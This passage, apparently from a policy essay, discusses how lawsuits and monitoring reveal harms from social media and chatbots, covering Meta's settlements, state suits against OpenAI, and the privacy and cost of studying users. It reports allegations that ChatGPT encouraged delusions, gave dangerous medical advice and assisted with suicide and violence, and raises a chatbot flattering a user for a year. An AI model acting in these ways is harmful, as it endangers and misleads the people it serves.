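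The two sides contested the evidence on cause throughout. Kuhl had allowed ten of the plaintiffs' experts to testify, although she found that many of the studies they relied on showed only correlations (*Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*, 2025). A psychiatrist for the defense told the jury that genetics and outside stresses more likely explained K.G.M.'s illnesses. Jurors did not have to find that social media was the main cause or estimate its average effect on teenagers, so the verdict adds little to the scientific evidence.

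Juries can also award damages, and companies can settle, before there is good evidence that a product caused the harm claimed. Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1995 facing thousands of claims that its implants caused diseases throughout the body. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine found no good evidence that they did, though it confirmed that implants often ruptured or hardened.

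The states' case against Meta was much larger. Attorneys general began investigating Instagram in 2021, Massachusetts and many other states sued in 2023, and a trial opened in August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), and it admitted no wrongdoing. The changes for teenagers include a default limit of two hours a day, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and no counts of likes on their own posts (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta*, 2026). The settlement does not restrict infinite scroll. In a separate case that month, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people.

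All this came late for the people affected. Instagram launched in 2010, 11 years before the joint investigation and 16 years before the settlement. K.G.M. was 20 by the time a jury heard her case. Courts usually can't act until someone has been injured, so lawsuits are a poor way to find harms that take years to appear.

Litigation is better at revealing what a company already knows. Tennessee's attorney general told a jury that Meta's own research had shown employees the harm to teenagers but that the public "warning never came," according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. Settlements can stop this process. A second Los Angeles case ended during jury selection this fall after Meta and then Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled.

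Meta's settlement with the states gives an independent auditor access to the company's raw data and internal documents, which is more than any outside researcher has for most AI products. But the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, according to an expert quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The 1998 tobacco settlement was more useful in this respect because it made millions of documents public.

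States have moved faster on chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, according to Tech Policy Press. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

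These alleged harms are severe, and each has a victim and often a transcript. There is no obvious victim or transcript when a student learns slightly less algebra because a chatbot did her homework. She would find it very hard to sue, but a state might be able to, because consumer protection law generally lets a state act against misleading claims about a product without proving injury to a particular person. The state would still need to show that the claims were misleading, which would require long studies that hardly exist yet.

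### The costs of looking

A person or a program has to read a year of a user's conversations to find out whether a chatbot has flattered that user all year. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor, so a monitoring system could easily become more dangerous than the harm it is meant to detect. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, with consent, keeping it only briefly, and giving users controls over what the chatbot remembers. Protecting only some users also reduces privacy. Under its settlement, Meta must distinguish children and teenagers from adults, which in practice means estimating the age of adults too, although the company can't require government identification. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the settlement bad for all users and especially for teenagers in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement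 is a Bad Deal for Teens* (2026).

Monitoring can also favor large companies. Following 10,000 users for several years might cost a few million dollars, which is trivial for OpenAI or Google but could ruin a small competitor. Big companies may even want monitoring rules. Meta owes roughly $5 billion of its settlement only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions on teenagers, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta is trying to shift the whole industry toward strict age checks. Monitoring rules would also miss AI models that people download and run themselves, because no company sees those conversations.

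Anyone who tracks many outcomes will find some false alarms. Researchers who test 20 outcomes in each of 10 age groups make 200 comparisons, and by the usual 5 percent standard about 10 of them would look statistically significant even if AI had no effect. They can rule out most of these false alarms by testing the significant results again in new data, but that takes another year or two.

Delaying a product that works can also do harm. If a tutoring program really helps, students in the last schools to get it go without that help in the meantime. Li and colleagues respond that the evidence required should match the risk, so a tool for one narrow task would need far less study than a companion that people confide in every day. They also suggest that companies try out easily reversible safeguards while the longer studies run. This is sensible for new products, but hundreds of millions of people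 already use general-purpose chatbots for both homework and companionship, and a long study of these users would have to start after they had begun using the product.
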